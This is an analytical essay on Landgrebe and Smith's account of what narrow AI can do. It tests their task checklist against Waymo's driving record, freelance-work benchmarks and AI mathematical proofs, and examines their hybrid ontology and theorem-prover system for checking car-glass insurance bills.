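# Barry Smith on what narrow AI can achieve and how it should be built

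## The distinction behind the advice: logic systems and complex systems

Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo who works mainly on applied ontology, which involves writing formal, computer-readable accounts of what kinds of things a domain contains and how they relate. Smith's Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is a set of very general categories on which other researchers build ontologies of their own fields, and this work led to an international standard, ISO/IEC 21838. Smith also writes about artificial intelligence with Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur. They argue that no machine will ever match the general intelligence of human beings, but that AI for bounded tasks is very useful.

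Most of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Routledge, 2022) argues for the negative claim. The last chapter, "AI spring eternal", makes the constructive claim, and in the foreword the authors call themselves "fervent optimists" about the kinds of AI that are achievable. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument and the closing chapter. According to its biographical note, Landgrebe founded Cognotekt, a German company that has supplied AI systems for insurance claims, real estate management and medical billing since 2013. Landgrebe therefore has a commercial interest in the approach the authors recommend, which matters wherever the evidence for it comes from Landgrebe's own systems.

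### Two kinds of system

Landgrebe and Smith define general AI (AGI) as AI that would cope with the problems of the human world, including new ones, at least about as well as people do. Narrow AI works within a fixed range of tasks, though the range may be enormous. They base their view that only narrow AI is possible on a distinction between two kinds of system.

A logic system is one whose behaviour people can predict with logic and standard mathematics. Working machines and computer programs are logic systems. A complex system, such as an organism or the weather, is one that Landgrebe and Smith think no mathematical model can predict well enough for engineering. A system can be complicated without being complex in this sense. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that a program with billions of parameters is complicated but still a logic system.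 A review in *The Hat Cupboard* lists temperature sensors, cars and smartphones as everyday logic systems, and the climate, unemployment and the stock exchange as complex systems. The same object can also change from one kind to the other. Landgrebe and Smith's example is a nuclear reactor, which is a logic system until it gets out of control and becomes a complex one.

They list seven properties of complex systems. The explanations here largely follow a review on Philosophie.ch by Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal.

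1. Evolutionary character: elements come and go, the system's boundary shifts, and new types of element or interaction can appear.
2. Element-dependent interactions: the parts play different roles and may change them, as proteins do in a cell.
3. Force overlay: several of the basic physical forces act together.
4. Non-ergodicity: averages over the states that the system could be in do not predict the path that it takes.
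5. Drivenness: a supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
6. Context-dependence: the border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing, and with it the states that the system can occupy.
7. Chaos: small differences at the start may lead to large differences later.

In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that any one of these properties makes a system complex, and that a logic system has none. This standard is easy to meet, and Simon suspects that some software meets it. While a neural network is in training, for instance, its parameters change, and the procedure that adjusts them often gets stuck in one region of the possible settings, which is non-ergodic behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a program may produce output resembling that of a complex system without being one. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport,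 a computer scientist at Smith's university, objects that the book comes close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can predict, in which case their unpredictability is not a discovery. The seven properties are probably more useful to an engineer as warning signs than as a yes-or-no test.

### Statistical models, ontologies and theorem provers

Three kinds of component recur in the systems that Landgrebe and Smith recommend. One is the statistical model, which an algorithm fits to data and which returns a probable output for an input. Landgrebe and Smith (2019) give the example of a spam filter in *Making AI Meaningful Again*. Developers collected millions of emails that recipients had marked as spam or valid. An algorithm then adjusted the numbers in a very long equation until its results came close to the recipients' decisions. For a new email, the equation gives the more probable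 label. Neural networks are one kind of statistical model.

This kind of training minimises the average error over n examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the model, xᵢ an email, yᵢ its recipient's label and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. A low average error predicts good performance on future emails only if they come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning that the same sorts of email turn up about as often as before. When spammers change their habits, the filter gets worse and gives no warning.

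Landgrebe and Smith trace this weakness to non-ergodicity, which they illustrate with a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, since ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps playing loses about 5% a round, because the growth factor over time is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. With a starting stake of $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is over $13,000, but the typical player has about 50 cents left.

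The average over the crowd is thus a very poor forecast for the individual. But the odds in this game never change, so anyone who knows them can calculate the typical player's outcome exactly. Non-ergodicity alone therefore does not make a system impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith add that the toy case does not carry over to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. In practice, fitted models fail because the distribution changes, and it changes far more in some tasks than in others.

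For bounded tasks, Landgrebe and Smith want to supplement statistical models with prior knowledge that designers put in by hand. An ontology is one way to store it. An ontology for car repair might record that a rear window is a kind of car window, that a car window is part of a car, and that a replacement involves an old part and a new one. BFO supplies the top layer, where the window falls under "object" and the replacement under "process". Landgrebe and Smith say that by 2019 some 300 ontology projects used BFO as their top layer, which made it easier to combine and reason over their data.

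A theorem prover is a program that checks whether one logical formula follows from others. From "every rear window is a car window" and "line 4 of this bill charges for a rear window", it can derive that line 4 charges for a car window. Landgrebe and Smith's insurance system uses such derivations to decide whether a line p on a repair bill matches a line q in the applicable repair standard. It accepts the match only if it can derive both q from p and p from q. Landgrebe and Smith concede that logic-based programs do not generalise beyond what their designers wrote down, but point out that these programs report their failures, which a statistical model on its own does not do.

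### Why the authors count ChatGPT as narrow

The argument against general AI starts from the premise that computers execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Engineering human-level intelligence would therefore require a model that predicts the behaviour of the human brain and nervous system. Because these form a complex system, nobody can build such a model, and so nobody can build the machine. Landgrebe and Smith (2019) made an earlier version of this case in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, using a conversation between Mary and Jack. Mary's seventh remark reminds Jack of something from the third round and then of a memory that Mary knows nothing about, so his answer makes sense to him but seems to her to come out of nowhere. They conclude that no collection of recorded dialogues could teach a program all such connections. Their practical advice requires only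 the premise that fitted models are dependable where the data show a repeating pattern and undependable where they do not. One can accept that premise and still reject the claim that general AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use the same reasoning to decide which existing systems count as narrow. They call AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, a "stunning achievement". They attribute its success to Go's fixed rules, which determine everything that can happen in the game and so allow two algorithms to generate suitable training data by playing each other. This is possible in few activities outside games.

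They also class machine translation as narrow, even though it covers many languages and almost any topic, because the parameters learned from its training data fix what each release can do. In January 2019 they gave Google Translate a German sentence about ordering a man named Mehl to run. "Mehl" is also the German word for flour, and the program translated it that way because its training data held too few examples of surnames used in the military manner. Newer systems may well get this sentence right, but in their view that would show only that the training data now cover it.

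ChatGPT falls into the same class. They wrote in 2024 that it has a very large repertoire but can respond only to prompts that relate to its training material, whereas general AI would have to deal with novel situations. This sense of "narrow" is unusual. Rapaport uses the common one, in which a narrow system typically does the one job its designers had in mind, as a chess program plays chess and cannot do algebra. A chatbot that translates, writes code and answers legal questions is hardly narrow in that sense.

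It is also hard to check whether a model is confined to what its training data cover when those data include much of the web. Landgrebe and Smith argue that many high benchmark scores reflect test questions that had leaked into the training data. They cite OpenAI's February 2026 decision to stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, after the company found flawed tasks and signs of such leakage. But they grant that a compromised test does not prove that models lack the ability, and that models are still improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to resist leakage. So the label "narrow" rests more on their theory than on measurement, and the evidence to weigh against it is AI's success with problems nobody had solved before.

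### Would an approximate model be good enough?

Both Rapaport and Simon object that intelligence may not require the sort of model that Landgrebe and Smith declare impossible. Rapaport notes that every model leaves something out, but that people also manage to act on incomplete knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof; Rapaport would ask instead whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He adds that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that no known mathematics can model the brain. They offer no proof that none ever could, which would have to resemble the proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem).

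Simon points out that computational models of hurricanes are imperfect but arguably the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes. If what people achieve with these models counts as coping, then imperfect models are enough. If it does not, then people cannot cope either, and it would be odd to demand more of a machine. Simon also uses hurricanes to argue that an AI might reach human-level intelligence without reproducing any particular brain. Forecasters may never predict, to the minute and the square mile, when and where a particular storm will reach land, yet they can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do.

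Landgrebe and Smith answered both critics in 2024. They denied Rapaport's charge that they had required a perfect emulation. They claim that mathematics cannot model such systems exactly enough to help, and that even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error is out of reach. They agreed with Simon that the coping argument has a flaw, but said that it was Simon's argument, not one from their book. They do not think that ChatGPT comes any closer to intelligence by producing output somewhat like a human being's.

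Rapaport misreads the authors when he equates "adequate" with "perfect". In the introduction to their book, they explain adequate models by reference to the requirements that a system must meet, so adequacy was always relative to a purpose. But if adequacy depends on the purpose, the impossibility argument concerns only one extremely demanding purpose, the emulation of human intelligence, and does not rule out adequate models for less demanding ones.

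Landgrebe and Smith accept this in several places. In the 2024 reply they allowed that the solar system behaves nearly like a logic system if one considers only gravity, and that a doctor who recognises flu in a particular patient's throat is using a simple approximation. They insisted, though, that good simplifications are hard to achieve and cover very few complex systems. They also said that no mathematical model exists for the friction that slows a car or aircraft tyre, and that a machine's testing scheme need not be mathematical. By 2026 they were describing large language models as computable partial models of a complex system, and as very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output. The last chapter of the first edition has a section titled "AI for complex systems".

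Someone choosing a task for AI therefore doesn't need to settle the debate over general intelligence. Almost any office task involves a complex system, since people write the emails and send the bills. A spam filter doesn't need a theory of why people send spam, only a fairly stable link between the contents of an email and its label. It is more useful to ask what the system has to get right, how often it may be wrong, and who will notice when it is. A rough model is good enough where mistakes do little harm or a competent person reviews the results. Landgrebe and Smith's insistence on predictability is most justified where one undetected error could kill, and in 2019 they ruled out leaving nuclear power stations or intensive care units to machine learning alone.

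## Deciding whether a task suits narrow AI

Even where mistakes are acceptable, a task may give a statistical model nothing to learn from. In *Making AI Meaningful Again*, Landgrebe and Smith list four conditions that a task must meet before a model fitted to examples can do it, and they later add that the environment must be stable. These conditions are part of a critique of neural networks, but anyone with a task to automate can also use them as a checklist.

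### Five questions to ask about a task

1. Are there enough examples? Each has to pair an input with the right output, such as an email with its recipient's verdict on it.
2. Are the examples in digital form? If a clerk settles claims over the phone and records only the result, a computer has no input to learn from.
3. Are they consistent? Similar inputs should lead to similar outputs.
4. Do they cover the variation that the system will meet in use? The more complicated the task, the more examples this takes.
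5. Will the link between input and output stay as it is? Landgrebe and Smith warn that even a minor change on either side can quickly make a model invalid.

Inconsistent examples limit a model's accuracy, and more data does not raise that limit. Suppose that 70% of recipients mark a certain kind of newsletter as spam and 30% keep it. A filter whose only input is the email does best by marking it as spam every time, and it will still be wrong for 30% of recipients. In general, if p(x) is the share of people who label input x as spam, the lowest error rate such a model can reach is the average of min(p(x), 1 − p(x)) over all inputs. A team can roughly estimate this limit before building anything by asking two competent people to label the same few hundred cases separately. If they often disagree, the model will make many errors.

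Landgrebe and Smith use spam filtering as their example of a suitable task and the oil price as their example of an unsuitable one.

| Question | Spam filter | Oil price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enough examples? | Yes: millions of emails with recipients' labels | Doubtful: about 10,000 daily prices since Brent futures began trading in 1988 |
| Digital? | Yes | Prices yes, the political events behind them only in part |
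| Consistent? | Mostly | No: similar events can move the price in different directions |
| Variation covered? | Mostly: new spam tends to resemble old spam | No: the next war or embargo may resemble no earlier one |
| Stable? | For a time, then the filter needs retraining | No |

They reject the oil price because geopolitical and economic events have no consistent relation to the price of Brent crude. The other doubts in the table follow from the same reasoning. Spam passes because email users, who lose time or money when they make mistakes, have good reason to become expert at recognising it.

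Some time series are easier to forecast than the oil price. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith accept that neural networks predict road traffic, solar power output and electricity consumption well. These series have long records, low variance and repeating patterns, such as the daily and weekly rhythms of traffic. Models predict exchange rates reasonably well in the short term but worse in the medium term, where the outcomes are erratic. Whether a forecasting task passes the checklist may therefore depend on how far ahead the system has to predict.

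The demand for examples is now the most outdated requirement. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith fairly objected that few organisations outside the internet giants had enough data to train a model for a complicated task. Developers now train one large model on general material and then adapt it to many tasks, a practice Landgrebe (2022) describes in *Certifiable AI*. A firm with 500 old letters can start from such a model, but it still needs its own examples to find out whether the system works. A general model also doesn't make inconsistent decisions consistent or keep the firm's environment from changing.

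### Where machines do better than people

Landgrebe and Smith explain that a model that imitates people can do better than the average person if its designers choose whom it imitates. Designers of a driving model, for instance, can favour examples that resemble the driving of mature women over those that resemble the driving of teenage boys. They can also use only labels that experts have checked. Choosing the data this way already puts a little prior knowledge into the system.

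Landgrebe and Smith distinguish efficiency (lower cost per unit) from effectiveness (higher quality per unit). They expect machines to be more efficient than people at narrow, repetitive work that is easy to represent digitally, such as complex industrial automation. They expect machines to be more effective at searching for patterns. Their example is the 2018 discovery by Ryan Poplin and colleagues that a neural network can detect cardiovascular risk factors in images of the retina.

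Machines can win on both counts in games and in activities that designers can set up like games. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for each. Landgrebe and Smith stress that the machine must be able to compute the score itself, because it may need millions of rounds. In Go, it counts captured stones and occupied territory. They accept that the method extends to clearing debris, where the machine can count the units removed, but not to conversation, where nobody can define winning.

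In 2022 Landgrebe added a case in which a statistical model can be almost exact. Where deterministic laws of nature dominate a production process, a model fitted to assembly-line data may in effect be a model of a logic system. A neural network can then perform quality control with very high precision, and could even meet the certification standard without a logical component. Landgrebe also notes that mass production of AI had so far succeeded mainly in fields such as online advertising, where approximate answers are good enough. A task can therefore suit narrow AI either because physical laws keep errors rare, as in factory inspection, or because errors do little harm, as in advertising.

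### The forecasts and exclusions of 2019

Landgrebe and Smith named three applications they thought possible in the near future: driving on a highway in average or near-average weather, searching for patterns in sciences such as biology and astronomy, and using maintenance robots to remove nuclear waste.

The forecast about science has been fairly accurate. Landgrebe has praised AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an achievement "at the very apex of human culture". In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith noted that AlphaFold performs excellently on proteins related to known structures and less well on families with no known structure. This is to be expected of a model whose training examples cover only part of a field.

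They also excluded tasks with natural language input, where they wrote that neural networks never outperform people. And they ruled out relying on machine learning alone for driving cars, nuclear power stations and intensive care. One reason was that tiny changes to an input can produce absurd results. In an experiment they cite, slightly altering an image made a network label a flagpole as a labrador. This exclusion is consistent with their forecast about highways, because they allowed for systems that add prior knowledge to learning.

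### Driving

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in American cities. The company calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes in 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's figure of an 82% reduction. Together, the two figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance.

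Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but an outside study found similar ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind a person would typically report to the police. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The advantage ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, but Waymo did slightly worse than people in Austin, where the sample was small, so a safety figure from one city may not hold in another.

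Rapaport asked whether self-driving cars have fewer serious accidents than people, and on the evidence so far Waymo's do. Landgrebe and Smith gave highway driving, where traffic is more uniform, as their example of what was near, though they did not predict that driverless cars would fail in cities. City streets have turned out to be manageable, but Waymo had to stop driving on freeways in November 2026.

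On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the agency acted because three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and because of a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a widely shared video showed a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The order covers only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

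A construction closure is a good example of an unstable environment. The lane looks much as it did the day before, but cars should now stay out of it. Landgrebe and Smith warned in 2019 that a model in this position fails without alerting anyone. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones, and the warning plausibly applies to them. This is unproven, because Waymo was still evaluating its cars' performance when it announced the pause, the second of its kind of the year. The agency found that cars kept entering construction zones even after Waymo had taken corrective steps over similar incidents in May. Construction zones are common, so a shortage of training examples may not fully explain the failures.

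Whether Waymo refutes the view that machine learning alone should be ruled out depends on how its system works. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's detailed maps as a "prior", information the car has before it sets off. Separate software checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that breaks them. Both features resemble what Landgrebe and Smith recommend. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the cars' onboard software, defends this design in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), where he warns that rivals take risks by relying on a single model from sensors to steering. Waymo is also defending its lead over those rivals.

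But the checking layer also uses AI, and Waymo prefers a few large learned models to "brittle human priors". *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training that adjusts Waymo's whole main model at once, although the model also produces explicit lists of objects and road features that other software can check. Waymo has made driving somewhat like a game by having the driving model practise in a simulator, where it receives rewards and penalties, while another model, the Critic, picks out poor driving for correction. This goes well beyond the debris-clearing that Landgrebe and Smith had in mind, but it follows their rule that a machine must be able to do the scoring.

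Waymo's record therefore does not contradict the exclusion, because Waymo does not rely on learning alone. It does show that a system can be safer than human drivers with far more learning and far less hand-written logic than Landgrebe and Smith's own designs. Wayve and Tesla would be better tests of the exclusion. Wayve trains one model for the entire driving task, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* recounts how Tesla replaced its older code with a similar design.

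### Freelance office work

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure how much freelance work AI can do. They give AI agents real projects that clients had paid for and count how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of the next-best models in its comparison.

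The 2019 checklist would have rejected most such work, because projects differ, clients describe what they want in ordinary language, and nobody has thousands of examples of the particular job. Landgrebe and Smith's pessimism about language was reasonable on the evidence they had. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* cites a test in which GPT-2, an early forerunner of ChatGPT, answered only 4.1% of the questions correctly. Landgrebe and Smith did expect automated dialogue to become useful for routine exchanges such as booking a haircut, and thought that such systems would in time satisfy a double-digit percentage of customer requests. But matching professionals on four in ten varied commissions is a much greater achievement, and it counts against excluding natural language.

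They could reply, perhaps correctly, that the projects resemble work in the training data, so the models have a large but still narrow repertoire. But between 2025 and 2026 the models improved while the projects became no more repetitive, so a judgment about whether a task suits AI may be out of date within a year.

An AI with a success rate of 41.3% still fails on most projects, and whether that rate is good enough depends on the cost of checking its work. Suppose a professional charges h for a project, an AI attempt costs a, a review costs c, and the AI succeeds with probability q. If the reviewer catches every failure and the professional then starts from scratch, trying the AI first costs a + c + (1 − q)h on average. This is less than h only if a + c < qh. For a $1,000 project, the attempt and review together must cost less than $25 at the 2025 success rate, or less than $413 at the 2026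 rate. Work that a client can judge at a glance therefore becomes suitable for AI much sooner than work whose faults take an expert days to find.

### Mathematics

In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that AlphaGo plays Go better than people but is not more intelligent, because it "cannot find novel solutions to problems it has not encountered before". They thought the same of other algorithms of its type and called ChatGPT narrow for a similar reason.

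An unsolved mathematical problem tests this view unusually well. The training data may contain the question and many failed attempts, but not an answer that nobody has found. In July 2026 AI solved the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about when one can reverse a calculation made of polynomials (Fortune, 2026). In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

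The same month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. This refutation came with a Lean proof too, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The result is especially hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's description of language models as reproducing the most frequent patterns in their training text. Many published results assumed the hypothesis, so a system that only repeated the prevailing pattern would have endorsed it.

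Part of their framework helps explain the success. Mathematics has fixed rules, and a proof checker can accept or reject an attempt without human help, which is what reinforcement learning needs. In this respect, mathematics is more like Go than conversation. Landgrebe and Smith did not draw this conclusion in 2019, though their rule about automatic scoring suggests it. The explanation is incomplete, however, because OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof a day before the Lean version existed. At least in that case, a Lean check of the finished proof did not guide the discovery.

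Landgrebe and Smith might also credit the human designers. They argued in 2024 that machine learning cannot be truly creative because people are as responsible for its output as they were for building Cologne Cathedral. Anthropic, which published its own refutation of the hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), says that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. People built the model, but they did not supply the idea. The mathematician Collas (2026) makes the more interesting objection that theorems and proofs are only the residue of mathematics, and that its real product is human understanding, which machines do not supply. This may well be right about mathematics, but the 2024 claim was about finding solutions, which machines have now done.

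### Could any result count against the theory?

If every success shows that the training data covered the task, no success can show that a system has gone beyond its data. The word "repetitive" has the same problem. NCOR Wiki's *Ontology and AI*, the notes for a course taught by Smith, includes the conclusion that AI is "a family of algorithms to automate repetitive events". But a new proof consists largely of familiar kinds of step, much as a new game of Go consists of familiar kinds of move. Almost any piece of work contains repetition if examined closely enough, so the description excludes almost nothing unless the person using it specifies beforehand what has to repeat.

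Landgrebe and Smith's argument against general AI does not depend on which tasks suit narrow AI. But they cannot define "narrow" as whatever AI turns out to do and also use the label as a guide to what AI will be able to do. It was a poor guide in mathematics and freelance work.

The stable-environment condition is easier to test because it predicts that a system that performs well will get worse, without warning, when the link between input and output changes. Before a trial, engineers can list the changes they expect to cause trouble, then introduce them and measure the result. The list would include a closed lane for a driverless car, and might include a new tax rate or a supplier's new layout for a system that reads invoices. If the system handles changes its designers did not prepare it for, or at least stops and requests help, that is evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's warning and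 a good reason to trust the system with more of the work.

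## Building the system: from a repair bill to a checked payment

Stopping to ask for help is one of seven things Landgrebe and Smith require of any AI that works with language in the real world. *Making AI Meaningful Again* gives an example of each.

| Requirement | What the system must do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactness | Give exact results where the task needs them | Checking and paying an insurance claim |
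| Security | Withstand slight changes to its input | Recognising a traffic sign after someone has tampered with it |
| Robustness | Cope with big changes, or report that it can't | Marking a text it cannot interpret for a person to read |
| Data parsimony | Learn from thousands to millions of examples | Answering letters after a few thousand examples of each type |
| Semantic fidelity | Interpret its input in context | Not classifying the US Declaration of Independence as hate speech, as Facebook's filter did in 2018 |
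| Inference | Work out consequences, and tell causes from correlations | Deriving the necessary actions from a hospital discharge summary |
| Prior knowledge | Use background knowledge to interpret a situation | Inferring from a customer's declaration of inability to pay that someone had requested payment |

An insurer has reason to value exactness for its own sake, but prior knowledge only if it improves the results. Landgrebe and Smith believe that prior knowledge does improve them, and that only a hybrid system, which combines statistical models with logic, can meet all the requirements on the list.

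### Turning text into formulas

The simplest hybrid they describe uses neural networks to correct errors in a text and a statistical parser to work out the structure of each sentence. A program then draws inferences in propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". This loses much of the meaning, because propositional logic cannot look inside a statement. It has no way to express the general rule that every rear window is a car window. Their fuller method has three stages:

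text ⇝ Γ

Γ ⇝ Δ

Δ ⊢ φ, where φ belongs to Ω

The wavy arrow stands for automatic translation and ⊢ for "entails". Γ (gamma) is a set of formulas that preserve as much of the text's meaning as possible. For "John's father did not return. Now John is searching for him", Landgrebe and Smith give this formula:

father(x) ∧ john(y) ∧ mod(x, y) ∧ ¬Returnₚ(x) ∧ Searchesᵢ(x, y)

Here mod(x, y) links the father to John, and the subscript p marks the past tense. The subscript i indicates that the object of the search may not exist: John can search for a father who has died, though he cannot embrace him. Under the usual convention of putting the searcher first, the last part of the formula means that the father is searching for John. This is probably a slip, but a theorem prover would not detect it because it cannot check whether a formula matches the sentence.

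Capturing the full meaning of ordinary language requires a very expressive logic, one that can express statements about other predicates and about things that may not exist. Computers cannot use such a logic for practical reasoning, so the software rewrites Γ as Δ (delta), a collection of formulas in several simpler logics. First-order logic covers things and their relations, temporal logic covers before and after, and modal logic covers sentences like the one about John's search. Landgrebe and Smith require these logics to be complete, meaning that every conclusion that follows has a proof. They accept that Δ only approximates the original meaning.

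Experts write the ontology of the domain, Ω (omega), by hand. Each formula φ (phi) in it states something the business may need to establish, for example that a bill charges for a rear window. Suppose a garage writes "backlight", a trade term for a rear window. The ontology can contain the rule ∀x (Backlight(x) → RearWindow(x)), or "every backlight is a rear window", which lets the prover derive φ from the garage's wording.

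The prover also needs a time limit. In first-order logic, a search will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows, but may run forever if it does not. No program can always tell whether the conclusion follows, for much the same reason that none can solve the halting problem. After a fixed time, the software stops searching and passes the case to a human (handover). A longer limit reduces handovers but slows processing.

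Most of the language processing, including error correction and parsing, relies on learned models. Statistical models can also choose between readings of an ambiguous sentence. "Every man loves one woman" may mean that each man loves some woman or other, or that all love the same one. The software writes a formula for each reading and selects one by context. People write the ontology and configure the business process, which determines the order of the steps.

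### What ontologies and BFO contribute

Ontologies have had their greatest success in biology. After the Human Genome Project, biologists had many new types of entity to describe, and the Gene Ontology gave them a shared vocabulary. It also records how the terms relate. Base-excision repair, for instance, is a kind of DNA repair, so a search for DNA repair genes can also return genes that researchers have labelled only "base-excision repair", which a plain keyword search would miss.

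An ontology of genes and one of diseases are easier to combine if both use BFO's categories, because both then classify a cell as an object and cell division as a process. On a repair bill, the same distinction would keep a system from matching a charge for the part with a charge for the labour, even if both lines contain "rear window". Landgrebe and Smith recommend BFO in general but do not mention it when they describe the car-glass system, so its results are not direct evidence for BFO.

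The Gene Ontology is also weak evidence that ontologies can drive automatic decisions. Biologists use it mainly to label, retrieve and analyse data, and they can judge the results before acting on them, whereas a claims system may act on its inferences without anyone checking them.

The effort of writing an ontology depends on how much it has to cover. The philosopher Patrick Hayes estimated in the 1980s that a program would need about 10,000 predicates to reason as people do about everyday physical objects. By contrast, Landgrebe and Smith say that experts in repair bills and insurance rules needed only minimal effort to write theirs. They add that the method can extend to other fields "in principle" without limit as the available ontologies grow. But someone would have to write those ontologies, and the effort for car windows is a poor guide to the effort for a field like internal medicine.

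### Six steps at carexpert

The main worked example is a system at carexpert, a company in Walluf, Germany, that checks insurance claims. Traditionally, a clerk compares each line of a repair bill with the standard for that repair, deducts whatever deviates from it and justifies the deduction in writing. The software does the same in six steps.

1. It converts the bill into a list of numbers (a vector). The text goes through the translation into logic, while prices and quantities go in directly.
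2. It identifies the type of bill, such as glass damage, and the subtype, such as a rear window. Either fixed rules or a statistical model can do this.
3. It retrieves the standard, or "benchmark", that most closely fits the bill, and fills in details such as the part number for that car model. Some benchmarks come from manufacturers. Others come from old bills, in which an algorithm finds patterns that people then curate.
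4. It pairs the lines of the bill with the lines of the benchmark, and uses the theorem prover to test each pair.
5. It subtracts the value of any items without a match from the reimbursement.
6. It explains the deductions in wording from the relevant standard documents.

The test in step 4 requires the bill line and the benchmark line to entail each other. Suppose the benchmark allows for a rear window and the garage has charged for a heated, tinted one. "Heated, tinted rear window" entails "rear window", so if the software checked only whether the bill line entails the benchmark line, it would accept the upgrade as the standard part. If the bill lists only "window", the benchmark line entails the bill line, so checking only that direction would accept a charge too vague to check. Checking both directions ensures that the software accepts only lines that mean the same thing. The software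 can also compare groups of lines, which helps when a garage combines glass and adhesive in one item and the benchmark lists them separately.

Gaps in the ontology can cause errors at step 5. If nobody has recorded that a backlight is a rear window, the prover may find no match, and a legitimate item might not be reimbursed. Landgrebe and Smith say the system detects when it cannot perform an essential inference and hands the case over. This should catch unknown words and searches that run out of time, but it is less clear how the system would detect a missing link between two terms it already has.

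### Time saved and errors made

According to Landgrebe and Smith, carexpert processes about 70,000 car-glass bills a year, worth over €50 million in total, or a little over €700 each. An expert in car mechanics takes 7 to 10 minutes per bill, and the system takes 250 milliseconds. At those rates, a year's bills would take experts 8,200 to 11,700 hours, roughly five to seven full-time jobs, and the system less than five hours.

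Landgrebe and Smith put the system's error rate below 0.3%, measured against the judgment of a group of human experts, and the best human error rate at 0.5%. If these are shares of bills, the system would make at most 210 errors a year and the best humans 350. If they are shares of lines, far more bills would contain an error. With ten lines per bill and independent errors, about 3% of the system's bills would contain one, and about 5% of the humans'. Landgrebe and Smith do not specify which they mean, or how many bills they tested. The number tested matters because in a test of 1,000 bills, error rates of 0.3% and 0.5% would produce about three and five errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

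Landgrebe and Smith published the paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, and the figures concern a product of Landgrebe's own company. They do not report how many bills the system hands over, which is a bigger problem than the conflict of interest. They attribute the system's low error rate to these handovers, and the bills it cannot process are probably harder than average. They may therefore be comparing the system's errors on easier bills with human errors on all bills.

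Suppose the system hands over 20% of bills, and that people make errors on 0.2% of the routine bills and 1.7% of the hard ones, an average of 0.5%.

| Hypothetical year | Bills | Errors if people check everything | Errors with the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine bills | 56,000 | 112 | 168 |
| Hard bills, which the system hands over | 14,000 | 238 | 238 |
| All bills | 70,000 | 350 | 406 |

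In this case the system is less accurate than people on the bills it processes, and introducing it raises the total number of errors. If people instead made errors on 0.5% of both kinds of bill, introducing the system would reduce the total from 350 to 238. Both published rates are correct in either case, so they don't show whether the system reduces errors.

The time saved depends much less on these assumptions. Even if 20% of bills went to people, the system would save between 6,500 and 9,300 hours a year. An insurer might well accept 56 extra errors in return, because each would usually concern part of a €700 bill. The economic case for the system is stronger than the claim that it is more accurate than people.

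### Would a neural network need billions of bills?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a neural network trained to do the whole job would need billions of bills with standardised appraisals to achieve comparable results. They give no calculation for this figure. The German market produces only 2 to 3 million car-glass bills a year, so collecting one billion would take more than 300 years. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimate that a translation model with 213 million parameters needs at least billions of examples to be useful even for rough translation. The model's developers used 36 million sentence pairs for French and 4.5 million for German, and Landgrebe and Smith considered the results poor.

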